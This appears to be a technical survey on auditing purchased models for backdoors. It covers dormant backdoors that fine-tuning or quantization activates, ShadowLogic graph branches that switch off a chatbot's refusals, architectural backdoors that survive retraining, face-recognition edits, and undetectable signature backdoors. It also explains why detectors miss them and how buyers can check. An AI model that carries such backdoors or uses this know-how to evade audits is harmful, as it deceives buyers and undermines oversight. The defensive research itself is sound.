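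Gloaguen and colleagues suggest a quick test that needs no fine-tuning. When they added a moderate amount of random noise to the released Llama model's weights, the advertising rate jumped from 0.3% to 99.1%. Compressing the weights to 4 bits had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues had proposed adding noise to dislodge a backdoor before fine-tuning, but here it exposes a dormant one. The buyer would have to try several noise levels, since a quarter of that amount raised the rate only to 0.6%. The test has worked on only one small model, and the keyword version would still require someone to guess the keyword.

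### A test of the whole audit

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the complete audit, because it runs detectors on backdoored models both before and after clean fine-tuning. Its attack targets image encoders, networks that turn images into general-purpose features for buyers to adapt.

In the main experiment, the buyer fine-tuned all of a ResNet-50, originally trained on everyday photographs, on satellite images of 45 kinds of scene. The attacker wanted the model to classify any image containing the trigger as "parking lot". The trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, when accuracy on images without the trigger was 92.9%.

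The attack success rate of 0.01% before fine-tuning is weaker evidence of dormancy than it would be in a working classifier, such as those tested by Ning and colleagues and by Shin and Park. At that stage, the model classified only about 2% of the satellite images correctly, no better than guessing among the 45 scene classes.

Besides Neural Cleanse, Jin and colleagues used DECREE, a detector for encoders that don't yet have the buyer's classes. It searches for a patch that makes the features of all images nearly identical and flags the model if the patch amounts to less than a tenth of the image.

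| Detector | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged before fine-tuning | Backdoored models flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Neural Cleanse flagged one model for the wrong reason, since the backdoor's target class, "parking lot", was not among the five classes it found most suspicious. A buyer would still have been right to reject the model, but a repair aimed at the class it named would probably have left the backdoor in place. Neural Cleanse's distinguishing advantage after fine-tuning was 0.20, and the other three results in the table amount to an advantage of zero.

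With five models per group, these figures are imprecise. If a detector flags none of $n$ backdoored models, the highest true detection rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 45% for $n=5$. The results are enough to rule out a reliable detector but not a mediocre one.

Dormancy can explain why the detectors failed before fine-tuning, but they also failed afterwards, when the trigger worked on 87% of images. They probably missed it then because it is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Both detectors look for compact triggers, and Neural Cleanse is known to miss diffuse ones even in ordinary backdoors. Jin and colleagues don't report scans of a model with the same trigger and no concealment, which would have shown whether the trigger's shape or the concealment caused the later failure. If the shape caused it, the buyer needs a different detector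 for the second scan, and changing the order of the steps won't help.

### Repairs that wear off

A buyer might skip detection and try to clean the model. Jin and colleagues tested this at both points and then fine-tuned each cleaned model on more clean data. MIMIC trains a cleaned copy using a reference encoder, either a clean one or, if the buyer has none, a pruned one. MARTINI reconstructs triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. The table gives attack success rates.

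| Repair | Right after the repair | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, before the buyer's fine-tuning | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Pruning, after it | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, before | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, before | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, after | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, after | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MARTINI, after | 99.9% | 81.5% |

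The middle column is misleading for repairs made before the buyer's fine-tuning, because the backdoor was dormant then. Pruning the fine-tuned model reduced the success rate of an active backdoor from 87% to 20%, but it also cut clean accuracy from about 93% to 62%, too low for anyone to deploy the model without further training. That training restored the accuracy, but the attack success rate more than doubled.

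MIMIC worked best when it ran after the buyer's fine-tuning and had a clean reference encoder, but a buyer who already has such an encoder may not need the vendor's model.

Jin and colleagues also tried DeDe, which checks individual images while the model is in use. It rejected 79% of clean images on the ResNet-50 models and 89% on the CLIP models. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 96% of the triggered images that DeDe let through.

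### Where the attack breaks down

CLIP-Inspector, a trigger-inversion detector for CLIP models, did far better than the other defences. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, and its repair cut the attack success rate to 2.15% with clean accuracy at 95%. If all scenes were equally common, about one satellite image in 45 (2.2%) would be a real parking lot, so the trigger had hardly any effect after the repair. The high accuracy indicates that the models had been fine-tuned, so a scan after fine-tuning can catch this backdoor, even with its diffuse trigger, if the detector suits the model.

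CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP models, and Jin and colleagues had to adapt it from another kind of tuning. They report no results on clean CLIP models, so its false positive rate in this test is unknown. By the same calculation as before, its five detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%.

The attacker must also predict what the buyer will use the model for. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker can guess the type of task and the meaning of the target class, and can collect some suitable examples. The attacker doesn't need the buyer's own images. When the buyer fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a different collection of satellite images that also had a parking-lot class, the trigger still worked on 94% of images.

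The attack failed when the buyer's data differed more from what the attacker expected. The researchers prepared a backdoored model for street photographs of house numbers, then let the buyer fine-tune it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with the same ten classes. The attack success rate was 45% after fine-tuning on house numbers and 0.04% after fine-tuning on MNIST, although the MNIST model classified 99.4% of its digits correctly. A vendor of door recognisers can easily foresee the buyer's task, but the publisher of a general-purpose encoder has to choose one task out of many and hope that some buyers fine-tune for it.

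The 45% and 0.04% come from a stricter measure than the usual attack success rate. It counts only images from other classes that the trigger moves into the target class, not images the model would have put there anyway. The difference can be large when there are few classes. On tissue slides from a hospital the buyer hadn't trained on, with "no tumour" as the target, the usual rate was 92% and the stricter rate was 72%.

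Success also depended on the network. When the buyer's satellite images came from a different collection, the strict rate was 87% for ResNet-50, 49% (±17 points) for CLIP and 40% for DINOv2, another widely used encoder. Most results are averages over five runs, but the only test with low-rank adapters, which had a usual rate of 55%, was run once.

The older attacks mostly failed under the same conditions. The table shows attack success rates before and after the buyer fine-tuned the whole model.

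| Attack | Satellite images, ResNet-50 | House numbers, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01%, 87.1% | 7.2%, 54.1% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0%, 12.3% | 11.7%, 53.8% |
| FAB | 97.3%, 22.4% | 99.9%, 52.3% |
| Latent backdoor | 1.3%, 2.3% | Not tested |

Hibernated Backdoor did as well as the new attack on house numbers but barely activated on satellite images, despite a 98% success rate on handwritten digits in the original study. FAB was clearly active before fine-tuning in both tests, but this is weak evidence about how it behaves in language models, for which Gloaguen and colleagues designed it. The comparison also comes from researchers with a competing attack, and it leaves out DeferBad. Still, the results suggest that a backdoor that activates reliably across buyers is considerably harder to build than the headline figures imply.

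### When to scan

These experiments support scanning the model both on arrival and after fine-tuning. For example, when Jin and colleagues put FAB into CLIP models, it worked on nearly all triggered satellite images on arrival but on only 2% after fine-tuning. A buyer who scanned only after fine-tuning might have kept buying from a malicious vendor.

The later scan has to examine the exact model that will be deployed. A copy fine-tuned with another optimiser, on other data or in fewer layers can't replace it, because each of these differences changed whether some backdoor activated. A short trial run can still help reject a bad model early, because the unwanted behaviour appeared after a few hundred training steps in the language models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

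A buyer who trains more layers still needs the second scan. Training more layers removed the latent backdoor and sometimes weakened DeferBad, but Poison-then-Hide activated when the buyer trained the whole network.

If a model changes after the second scan, it should be scanned again. If the buyer prunes a suspicious model and then fine-tunes it to recover its accuracy, the scan should come after the fine-tuning. A chatbot that the firm updates every month with new customer conversations should be scanned after each update, and a model that the firm compresses before installing should be scanned after compression. Where one company supplies the model and another fine-tunes it, as in Ning and colleagues' scenario, they should agree in advance who will scan the final version.

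The second scan should include behavioural tests as well as trigger inversion. The buyer can give the same inputs to the delivered model, the fine-tuned model and, if possible, a clean model fine-tuned on the same data. For a chatbot, these inputs should include harmless questions unrelated to its intended use, because the Llama and Phi-2 models put advertisements into their answers to such questions after training on mathematics or code.

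## Backdoors in the network's structure, or switched on by compression

Even a scan of the final fine-tuned weights can miss a backdoor, because the deployed model's behavior also depends on how its layers connect and on any changes the buyer makes to the weights after the scan, such as compressing them to fit a cheaper computer. A vendor can build a backdoor into the layer connections or design one that switches on when the weights are changed.

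### A backdoor in the wiring

A firm that downloads a door recogniser usually gets the weights together with an architecture definition, the code that specifies the layers and how they connect. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the definition. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that the definition itself can contain a backdoor, called an architectural backdoor. The altered networks include a small detector that receives the original image without any processing by the trained layers. For ordinary images, the detector outputs almost nothing. When a 3×3 checkerboard appears in the corner, it outputs numbers large enough to outweigh those from the rest of the network.

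A later attack on models that handle both images and text, by Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, is easy to write down. If $h(x)$ stands for the numbers that a layer normally passes on for input $x$, the altered layer passes on

$$h'(x) = h(x) + T(x)\,s,$$

where $T(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model toward the attacker's goal. On clean data $T(x)$ is always 0, so the extra term never affects the error and training has no reason to counteract it. Neurons that stay silent on clean images escape fine-tuning for a similar reason, but they still have weights, which a buyer could prune or reset. The trigger check has no trainable weights at all.

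The check has to be precise, though, because if it sometimes reacts to ordinary images, it causes errors during training and the other weights gradually learn to compensate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also ran an automated search for backdoored architectures, and fine-tuning removed nearly all the backdoors it found within a few epochs (passes through the training data). The only exceptions needed triggers with pixel values that no real image has.

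### From German to Belgian traffic signs

The researchers compared their backdoor with two stored in the weights, BadNets and the handcrafted kind. They counted any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success for the attack, so lower accuracy on those images means a stronger backdoor. The table shows the three attacks on CIFAR-10 before any fine-tuning. Each row is the best of 50 models, since an attacker can choose which one to release.

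| Attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% is what guessing would achieve, so at this stage the architectural backdoor has no advantage over BadNets.

In this test, the vendor trained a model on 19,829 images of German traffic signs, and the buyer fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of the corresponding Belgian signs. During fine-tuning, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, the handcrafted one vanished after one epoch, and the architectural one kept working throughout.

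It is a little surprising that the handcrafted backdoor disappeared so quickly, because Hong and colleagues designed theirs so that clean images would barely activate the neurons involved. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used their own implementation and switched to a new dataset, and either could explain the difference. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove a handcrafted backdoor, but not that it usually will.

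The checkerboard pushed every image into one class, but the attacker couldn't choose which, and the class sometimes changed during fine-tuning. That hardly matters for a traffic-sign model. At the office door, a stranger with a checkerboard badge would be recognised as some member of staff, which may be enough to get in. A version that targets a chosen class worked every time, even after complete retraining, but it needs an unusual output layer that a reviewer is more likely to notice.

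### Retraining from scratch

A very suspicious buyer might throw away the vendor's weights and keep only the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this by training each network from random weights to recognise 12 celebrities. This removed the BadNets and handcrafted backdoors, and the trigger affected those models no more than it affected a clean one. In the network with the altered architecture, the checkerboard trigger cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing. In the example images, that model classified every triggered face as Will Smith.

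They repeated the retraining 50 times for each attack on the celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. The architectural backdoor survived on all three datasets. On the faces, the trigger cut accuracy by up to a factor of ten. Accuracy on ordinary images fell modestly, but a buyer would notice this only by training an unaltered network for comparison.

So a buyer can retrain the network from scratch and still have the backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes architectural backdoors as persisting through full retraining.

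It is less clear how well the usual detectors would do. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that sends every image to one class, and the nine-pixel checkerboard is such a patch. But Neural Cleanse improves its candidate patch in small steps, and the backdoor's check stays near zero until the patch is almost complete, so the search has very little to guide it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues didn't run Neural Cleanse. They expect that defences which look in each incoming image for a patch that determines its classification would stop their attack, and that an attacker could get around those defences with a trigger spread over the whole image.

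### ShadowLogic

In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced a related technique called ShadowLogic. It alters a model's computational graph, which is the list of operations the model runs and the connections between them. Widely used file formats such as ONNX store this graph with the weights. Someone with access to the file can, without any training, add a branch that checks for a trigger and replaces the model's answer.

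HiddenLayer said from the start that such backdoors persist through fine-tuning. It published figures the following year in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), which tested a small camera model that reports whether a person is in view. The trigger, a red square, was meant to make the model report that nobody was there. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result before and after clean fine-tuning.

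| Model | Clean accuracy | Success of the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor planted by training | 67.4%, 77.3% | 73.8%, 35.7% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.8%, 77.4% | 100%, 100% |

The first row shows that the clean model already gave the attacker's answer for 36% of images with the red square, so a rate of 35.7% means that fine-tuning removed the trained backdoor completely. Fine-tuning did not affect ShadowLogic, which also survived conversion from PyTorch, a framework for training models, to ONNX and then to a format for NVIDIA's chips.

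The vendor ran this test itself, and its article ends by recommending its scanner. The comparison is also rather favorable to ShadowLogic, because the trained backdoor was weak. It lowered clean accuracy by nine points and worked on fewer than three-quarters of images. The main result is still credible, because it agrees with the traffic-sign test and fine-tuning cannot alter a fixed branch.

There is less evidence for language models. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, added a branch that switches off a chatbot's refusals when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% in Phi-3 and to 70% in Llama 3.2. They did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning in a language model, though they think this is plausible. The altered models took about 1.2% longer to answer, too little for a buyer to notice.

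### Comparing the structure with a trusted one

Retraining a large model takes weeks and doesn't help remove a structural backdoor, but the buyer can usually remove one in minutes by replacing the structure. Most purchased models use a published design, such as ResNet or Llama, so the buyer can get the definition from its original publisher and load the vendor's weights into it. The rebuilt model won't contain the backdoor's branch because the trusted definition doesn't include it.

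The loading step can itself produce evidence. Briglia and colleagues store their list $s$ among the model's weights, and a trusted definition has no place for it, so the buyer should set the software to report leftover or missing entries instead of skipping them. If all the entries match, the rebuilt model should give the same answers as the vendor's on ordinary inputs, apart from tiny rounding differences.

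A buyer who receives an exported file, such as ONNX, can also compare its graph with a reference. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) recommends keeping the intended architecture for this purpose and checking the exported graph against it for extra branches, unexpected gates and unfamiliar operations. The check should cover the exported file because a compromised conversion tool can add a branch during export without changing the source code. The buyer should also make the reference export with the same version of a trusted tool, or harmless differences in how tools name and combine operations will make the important differences hard to find.

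Graph viewers can display the added branch, and HiddenLayer coloured it red in its illustrations of small image models to make it obvious. An auditor of a language model has to find the branch without that highlighting, in a much larger graph. Schulz and colleagues also disguised their trigger check as ordinary matrix arithmetic, so a search for suspicious operations could miss it. Comparing the graph with a trusted one reveals any added operation, disguised or not, but someone still has to judge whether the difference is innocent.

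Schulz and colleagues propose hashing or signing the whole graph, keeping a public registry of trusted graphs, and comparing graphs automatically each time a company redeploys a model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data it covers changes, so a hash of only the weights would miss ShadowLogic. These measures work well against somebody who tampers with an honest publisher's file, but a dishonest vendor can sign a backdoored graph. They don't protect a buyer from such a vendor unless the registry holds an independent copy of the same design.

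Rebuilding leaves any backdoor in the weights untouched, so the buyer still has to run the rest of the audit. And if the vendor invented the architecture, there is no trusted version to compare it with. The buyer can then look for features that an architectural backdoor needs, such as a path that carries the raw input around the trained layers, or a component whose output never changes on ordinary data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. This is sensible for a simple classifier, but networks designed by automated search are so irregular that an extra path would be hard to spot.

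### Reading the code

Using a procedure from Langford and colleagues, Briglia and colleagues tested whether 14 machine-learning practitioners, mostly PhD students, could find a backdoor by reading a model's definition. Each participant received a clean and a backdoored definition for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor made up 1–1.5% of each altered file.

For the first 15 minutes, the participants only had to say which version they preferred. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten chose the backdoored BLIP, for reasons such as coding style and what looked like extra features. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, nobody found the one in BLIP, and several marked harmless code as suspicious.

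A professional auditor with a day and a clean copy would surely do better than the participants did in five minutes. But the participants were given the right files, while a real auditor would have to find them in a large repository. With the clean version, a file-comparison program would have shown the altered lines immediately.

Briglia and colleagues also built a check that runs while the model is in use. It measures how much the model's activations change direction from one layer to the next and raises an alarm if the pattern differs from what clean inputs produce. Setting it up requires only clean data.

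| Model | Triggered inputs detected | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 92.4% | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 2.6% |

These rates apply to single inputs, not whole models. If one request in 1,000 contained the trigger, the Qwen3-VL check would catch it but also flag about 26 harmless requests. That might be acceptable if flagged requests only go to a second model, but not if a person has to read each one. Like Anthropic's probes, the check can't show before deployment that a model has no backdoor.

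### Changes made after the audit

After the firm has rebuilt its chatbot from a trusted definition, fine-tuned it and scanned the result, it may still change the weights before deploying the model, most often by quantization, pruning or merging. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base, to combine their skills without further training.

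Each of these changes moves the weights away from the values the auditor examined, and an attacker can roughly predict how. Researchers had already built dormant backdoors for quantization and for pruning, but each worked only under the change it was made for, so a buyer who made a change the attacker didn't expect was fairly safe. In one test, a quantization attack succeeded 96% of the time after quantization and 1% after pruning.

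That protection now looks weak. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, October 2026), from an ETH Zurich group that overlaps with the one behind FAB, presents an attack that targets all three kinds of change at once. The group tested it on four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with three kinds of misbehaviour: complying with harmful requests, putting "McDonald" into unrelated answers, and replying in Chinese when the prompt contains a three-word trigger. They applied 13 transformations to each combination of model and misbehaviour, for a total of 156 setups. In 137 of them (88%), the transformed model misbehaved at least 20% of the time.

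The table shows part of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. NF4, GPTQ and GGUF are different methods of quantization.

| Form of the model | Complies with harmful requests | Inserts "McDonald" | Answers the trigger in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 45% | 17% | 95% |
| 4-bit, GGUF | 11% | 92% | 78% |
| A fifth of the weights pruned (Wanda) | 94% | 47% | 46% |
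| Three layers removed (ShortGPT) | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Merged with a clean model | 98% | 100% | 94% |

On the two main models, the released versions misbehaved no more than 6% of the time. The highest rate before any transformation was 13%, for harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, and the original Qwen2.5-7B already complied with 11% of those requests. Removing whole layers activated the backdoor least reliably and accounts for 10 of the 19 setups that stayed below 20%.

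The figures for harmful requests need some caution, because compression alone can weaken a model's refusals and Zhan and colleagues don't report how often clean models comply after the same compression. This doubt doesn't apply to the other two behaviours, since quantization alone doesn't make a clean model advertise hamburgers.

Benchmark scores might reveal some of these models. The Llama model with the Chinese-language backdoor scored 47.6% on a programming test, compared with 63.4% for the original, a drop that should make a buyer ask questions. The researchers say that benchmark scores don't trivially identify an attacked model, but that is true only of the advertising version, whose average score was slightly above the original's.

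### Small settings and ordinary fine-tuning

Whether the backdoor acts can depend on the compression settings the buyer chooses, so an auditor who finds nothing in one compressed version learns little about the others. When the researchers pruned the advertising model with Wanda, the advertising rate was 2% with 10% of the weights removed, 47% with 20% removed and 98% with 30% removed. GPTQ adjusts its rounding to a sample of text, and the rate was 16% with one sample and 82% to 95% with three others. At 8 bits instead of 4, the rate was 3%.

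The backdoor also worked with compression methods that the attack had not been built for. Five of the six tested activated the advertising in at least 96% of answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning could activate it too, although the attack didn't target fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless datasets, WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and CodeAlpaca (programming exercises).

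| Training steps | Advertising, CodeAlpaca | Advertising, WikiText | Chinese reply to trigger, CodeAlpaca | Chinese reply to trigger, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 71% | 5% | 93% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 14% | 94% |
| 400 | 0% | 69% | 0% | 95% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 88% |

CodeAlpaca did activate advertising in the earlier FAB experiments, most strongly in Phi-2. So a buyer can't rely on a list of safe datasets, because what activates a backdoor depends on how the attacker prepared the model. Zhan and colleagues leave open which properties of the data matter.

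### Auditing the file that will run

Zhan and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate models in the form they will deploy. The firm with the chatbot would therefore finish every change before the audit, including fine-tuning, merging, pruning, quantization and conversion to the final format. It would then audit the resulting file, record its hash, and install only a file with the same hash. If an engineer later switches from 8-bit to 4-bit quantization to save memory, the old audit no longer applies.

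As with FAB, reading a few dozen answers at that point would usually expose the advertising. The Chinese-language backdoor is harder to find, because the compressed Llama model almost never replied in Chinese without the trigger. Finding it requires a detector that can search for an unknown phrase, and the researchers report no tests of such detectors on their models before or after compression.

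Many detectors also can't run directly on a compressed file. Trigger inversion, for example, needs to calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and software built for fast deployment often doesn't support this. The auditor can usually convert the 4-bit weights back to floating-point numbers and scan those. The converted weights keep the rounding from compression, so the auditor scans nearly the same model that customers will use. The behavioural tests should still run on the compressed file itself.

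Quantizing every new model once, as a general test for dormant backdoors, would have exposed most of the attacks in the ETH study. But the researchers also built versions of the advertising backdoor that each targeted a single kind of change. Quantization to 4 bits did not activate the versions that targeted merging or the deletion of individual weights, and the version that targeted the removal of whole layers produced advertising in only 26% of its answers after quantization. The noise test that Gloaguen and colleagues suggested probably misses such backdoors too, because quantization error looks much like random noise. A firm that plans to prune its model therefore has to test the pruned model.

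## Backdoors that respond to one person or one input

An audit of the exact file that will run can still miss a backdoor if the detector looks for the wrong kind of trigger. Trigger inversion looks for one patch that works on every image, and an input-specific backdoor has no such patch.

Suppose the office door recogniser admits one particular stranger as Anna, a member of staff. When the auditor searches for a patch for Anna's class, the patch has to make the model recognise everyone else as Anna too, so it ends up about as large as the patches for the other classes. Anna's class then has a normal anomaly index, and the model passes.

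The auditor could instead search each image separately for a small change that fools the model, but this search would also find such changes in clean models, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong, as widespread in classifiers.

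### A face the model can't match

The door recogniser in earlier examples picks one name from a fixed list. Many face recognisers instead turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two embeddings by the angle between them. If the angle is below a threshold, the model treats both photographs as showing the same person. A firm can add a new employee by storing one photograph, without retraining the model. Such a model has no classes for Neural Cleanse to search.

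In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir planted two kinds of backdoor in FaceNet, a face-recognition model, by changing only its final layer. One makes the model treat two photographs of a chosen person as different people, so a camera network can't find or follow that person. The other makes it treat two chosen people as the same person, so one could travel on the other's passport. The trigger is the person's ordinary face, so nobody has to wear sunglasses or hold up a pattern.

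The table gives averages over 100 attacks on one version of FaceNet. LFW is a standard test with 6,000 pairs of photographs, and SLLFW is a harder version in which the two people in each non-matching pair look alike.

| Backdoor | Test | Accuracy on other people, before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person never matches | LFW | 99.35%, 99.32% | 97.4% |
| One person never matches | SLLFW | 94.85%, 94.69% | 99.5% |
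| Two people match each other | LFW | 99.35%, 99.30% | 94.8% |
| Two people match each other | SLLFW | 94.85%, 94.66% | 77.5% |

The two people don't have to look alike. The edited model matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson in 98.5% of pairs of photos. One model can hold many of these backdoors. When Zehavi and colleagues put backdoors for ten celebrities in the same model, each attack still worked more than 96% of the time, and accuracy on other people was 98.87%.

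Accuracy holds up because the edit removes very little. FaceNet's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and photographs of one person cluster around one direction in that space. To hide a person, the edited layer discards that direction. What remains of the person's embeddings points in almost random directions, so two photographs of the same face look unrelated. For two embeddings that lie at the same angle $\varphi$ from the space that remains, the angle between them changes from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ according to

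$$1-\cos\theta' = \frac{1-\cos\theta}{\cos^2\varphi}.$$

For the hidden person, $\cos^2\varphi$ is small and the angle grows a lot. For a randomly directed embedding, $\cos^2\varphi$ averages $511/512$, so the left side grows by only about 0.2%, which changes very few decisions.

A buyer who sets the threshold using look-alike pairs gets a stricter model. This reduced the success rate of the attack that merges two people from 94.8% to 77.5%, but slightly increased that of the other attack, because a stricter model rejects more matches of every kind.

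### What could reveal the edit

Zehavi and colleagues argue that detectors designed to find triggers would miss their backdoors, but they didn't test any. They proposed checking the final layer's rank, the number of independent directions in its output. Training leaves enough noise in the weights that a clean layer normally has full rank, here 512. Each backdoor lowers the rank by one, leaving a zero among the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer passes on each direction.

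They then describe a variant with full rank and normal-looking singular values that still ignores the chosen person. They explain why it should work but give no separate success rates for it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the attack has no rigorous guarantee against detection in general, so a different statistical check might still catch the variant.

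In this scenario, the attacker downloads a public model, edits it and presents the result as a fine-tuned version. A buyer who has the original model could look for the edit by subtracting the original final layer from the delivered one and calculating the rank of the difference. Honest training of the whole layer would usually change it in hundreds of directions, whereas the algebra of the attack and its variant implies that each backdoor changes only a few. A very low rank is therefore suspicious, though honest fine-tuning with low-rank adapters also produces one, and an attacker could disguise the edit with further training. Zehavi and colleagues did not test this check.

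The experiments didn't test fine-tuning either, and the only adaptation was the choice of threshold. If the buyer replaces the delivered final layer and trains a new one, the backdoor should disappear, because the attack leaves the earlier layers untouched. If the buyer continues training the delivered layer, the result is harder to predict. Photographs of the firm's staff provide little training signal for restoring a direction that matters mainly for someone who isn't in them.

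The most useful test may be to check people individually instead of relying on average accuracy. A firm with 500 employees can check that each employee's photographs match one another and that none of the 124,750 possible pairs of employees match. A watch-list operator can do the same for everyone on the list who has at least two photographs. This should expose either backdoor if the people concerned are on file. It can't expose a stranger whose face matches an employee's, because the firm has no photograph of the stranger.

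A second model could help when a backdoor responds to a stranger. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs two face models on every image and translates one model's embedding into the other's format. The system raises an alarm if the two embeddings disagree. Neither model has to be clean, as long as they don't contain the same backdoor.

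Unnervik and colleagues tested backdoors that needed both a particular person and a visible pattern. In one, Bruce Lee passes as Rowan Atkinson only when a checkerboard appears in the picture. With the alarm set to flag 1% of ordinary images, the system missed 22% of the triggered images on average and 49% with the worst pair of models. At 5%, it missed 4% on average and 13% at worst. At a door with 1,000 entries a day, those settings would produce about 10 and 50 false alarms a day. They did not try the method on edited final layers, but it should transfer reasonably well, because an unedited second model would still place the stranger and the employee far apart.

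### A signature for every input

Particular checks failed to detect the face backdoors, but there is no proof that other checks would fail too. Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, construct a backdoor that provably passes every feasible test based on inputs and outputs.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company then sells applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The change hides a digital signature in the application. Producing a signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature is valid for only one message, so each application needs its own.

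If $h$ is the honest model, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer the company chose} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A short proof shows that black-box tests fail. Suppose a tester could tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ by sending inputs and reading answers. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the tester must have sent one. Without the secret key, that would require forging a signature, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. Any efficient test therefore has a distinguishing advantage so close to zero that no realistic number of queries would help.

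The proof relies on one assumption, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. The proof covers only the model's answers, so a tester who measures response times might notice the extra computation, although the delay may be as slight as ShadowLogic's.

Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who has collected many signed inputs still can't sign a new one. If the bank finds one fraudulent approval, it can replay that application to confirm that the model misbehaves, but it can't use it to generate more test cases that trigger the backdoor.

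### Reading the weights

An auditor with white-box access can look for the signature check, because the model has to contain it. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it in their basic construction. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspecting the weights, but doesn't report an experiment in which auditors did so.

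An auditor would look for a group of units that runs beside the classifier and can override it, but never affects the answer on clean data. If the bank specified a standard architecture, comparing the network with the published definition should reveal any extra units. Finding them is harder if the vendor designed the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version with a compact check that looks more like part of an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that this version escapes inspection. They use a different method for the constructions that provably withstand full inspection of the weights.

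An auditor who finds the signature check still can't trigger the backdoor without a valid signature. But an unexplained signature check in a loan classifier is reason enough to reject the model. A bank that must keep the model running for a while could extract the public key and refuse any application that passes the check.

The construction is not limited to loan models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that later researchers extended it to image classifiers.

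### Surviving gradient descent

Fine-tuning on clean applications probably leaves the signature check intact. None of these applications contains a valid signature, so the check never affects an answer. As with silent neurons, the training error then doesn't lead the software to change the weights involved. Goldwasser and colleagues say this holds for most natural versions of their backdoor, but they present it as an intuition.

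They prove, more generally, that anyone can convert any neural network $N$ into a network $N'$ that gives the same answer to every input but that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot change. $N'$ is roughly three times as large as $N$.

The new network contains three copies of the old one, and the majority decides the answer. Changing any single weight in a copy can change at most one vote, so the other two copies still determine the outcome. The last unit, which counts the votes, tolerates small changes in its own weights too. For every weight $w_i$ and every input $x$, therefore,

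$$\frac{\partial N'(x)}{\partial w_i}=0.$$

A step of gradient descent replaces the weights $w$ with $w-\eta\nabla\ell(w)$, where $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla\ell(w)$ combines the derivatives above, which are all zero, so the weights don't change. They still don't change with more data, more steps or a different measure of error.

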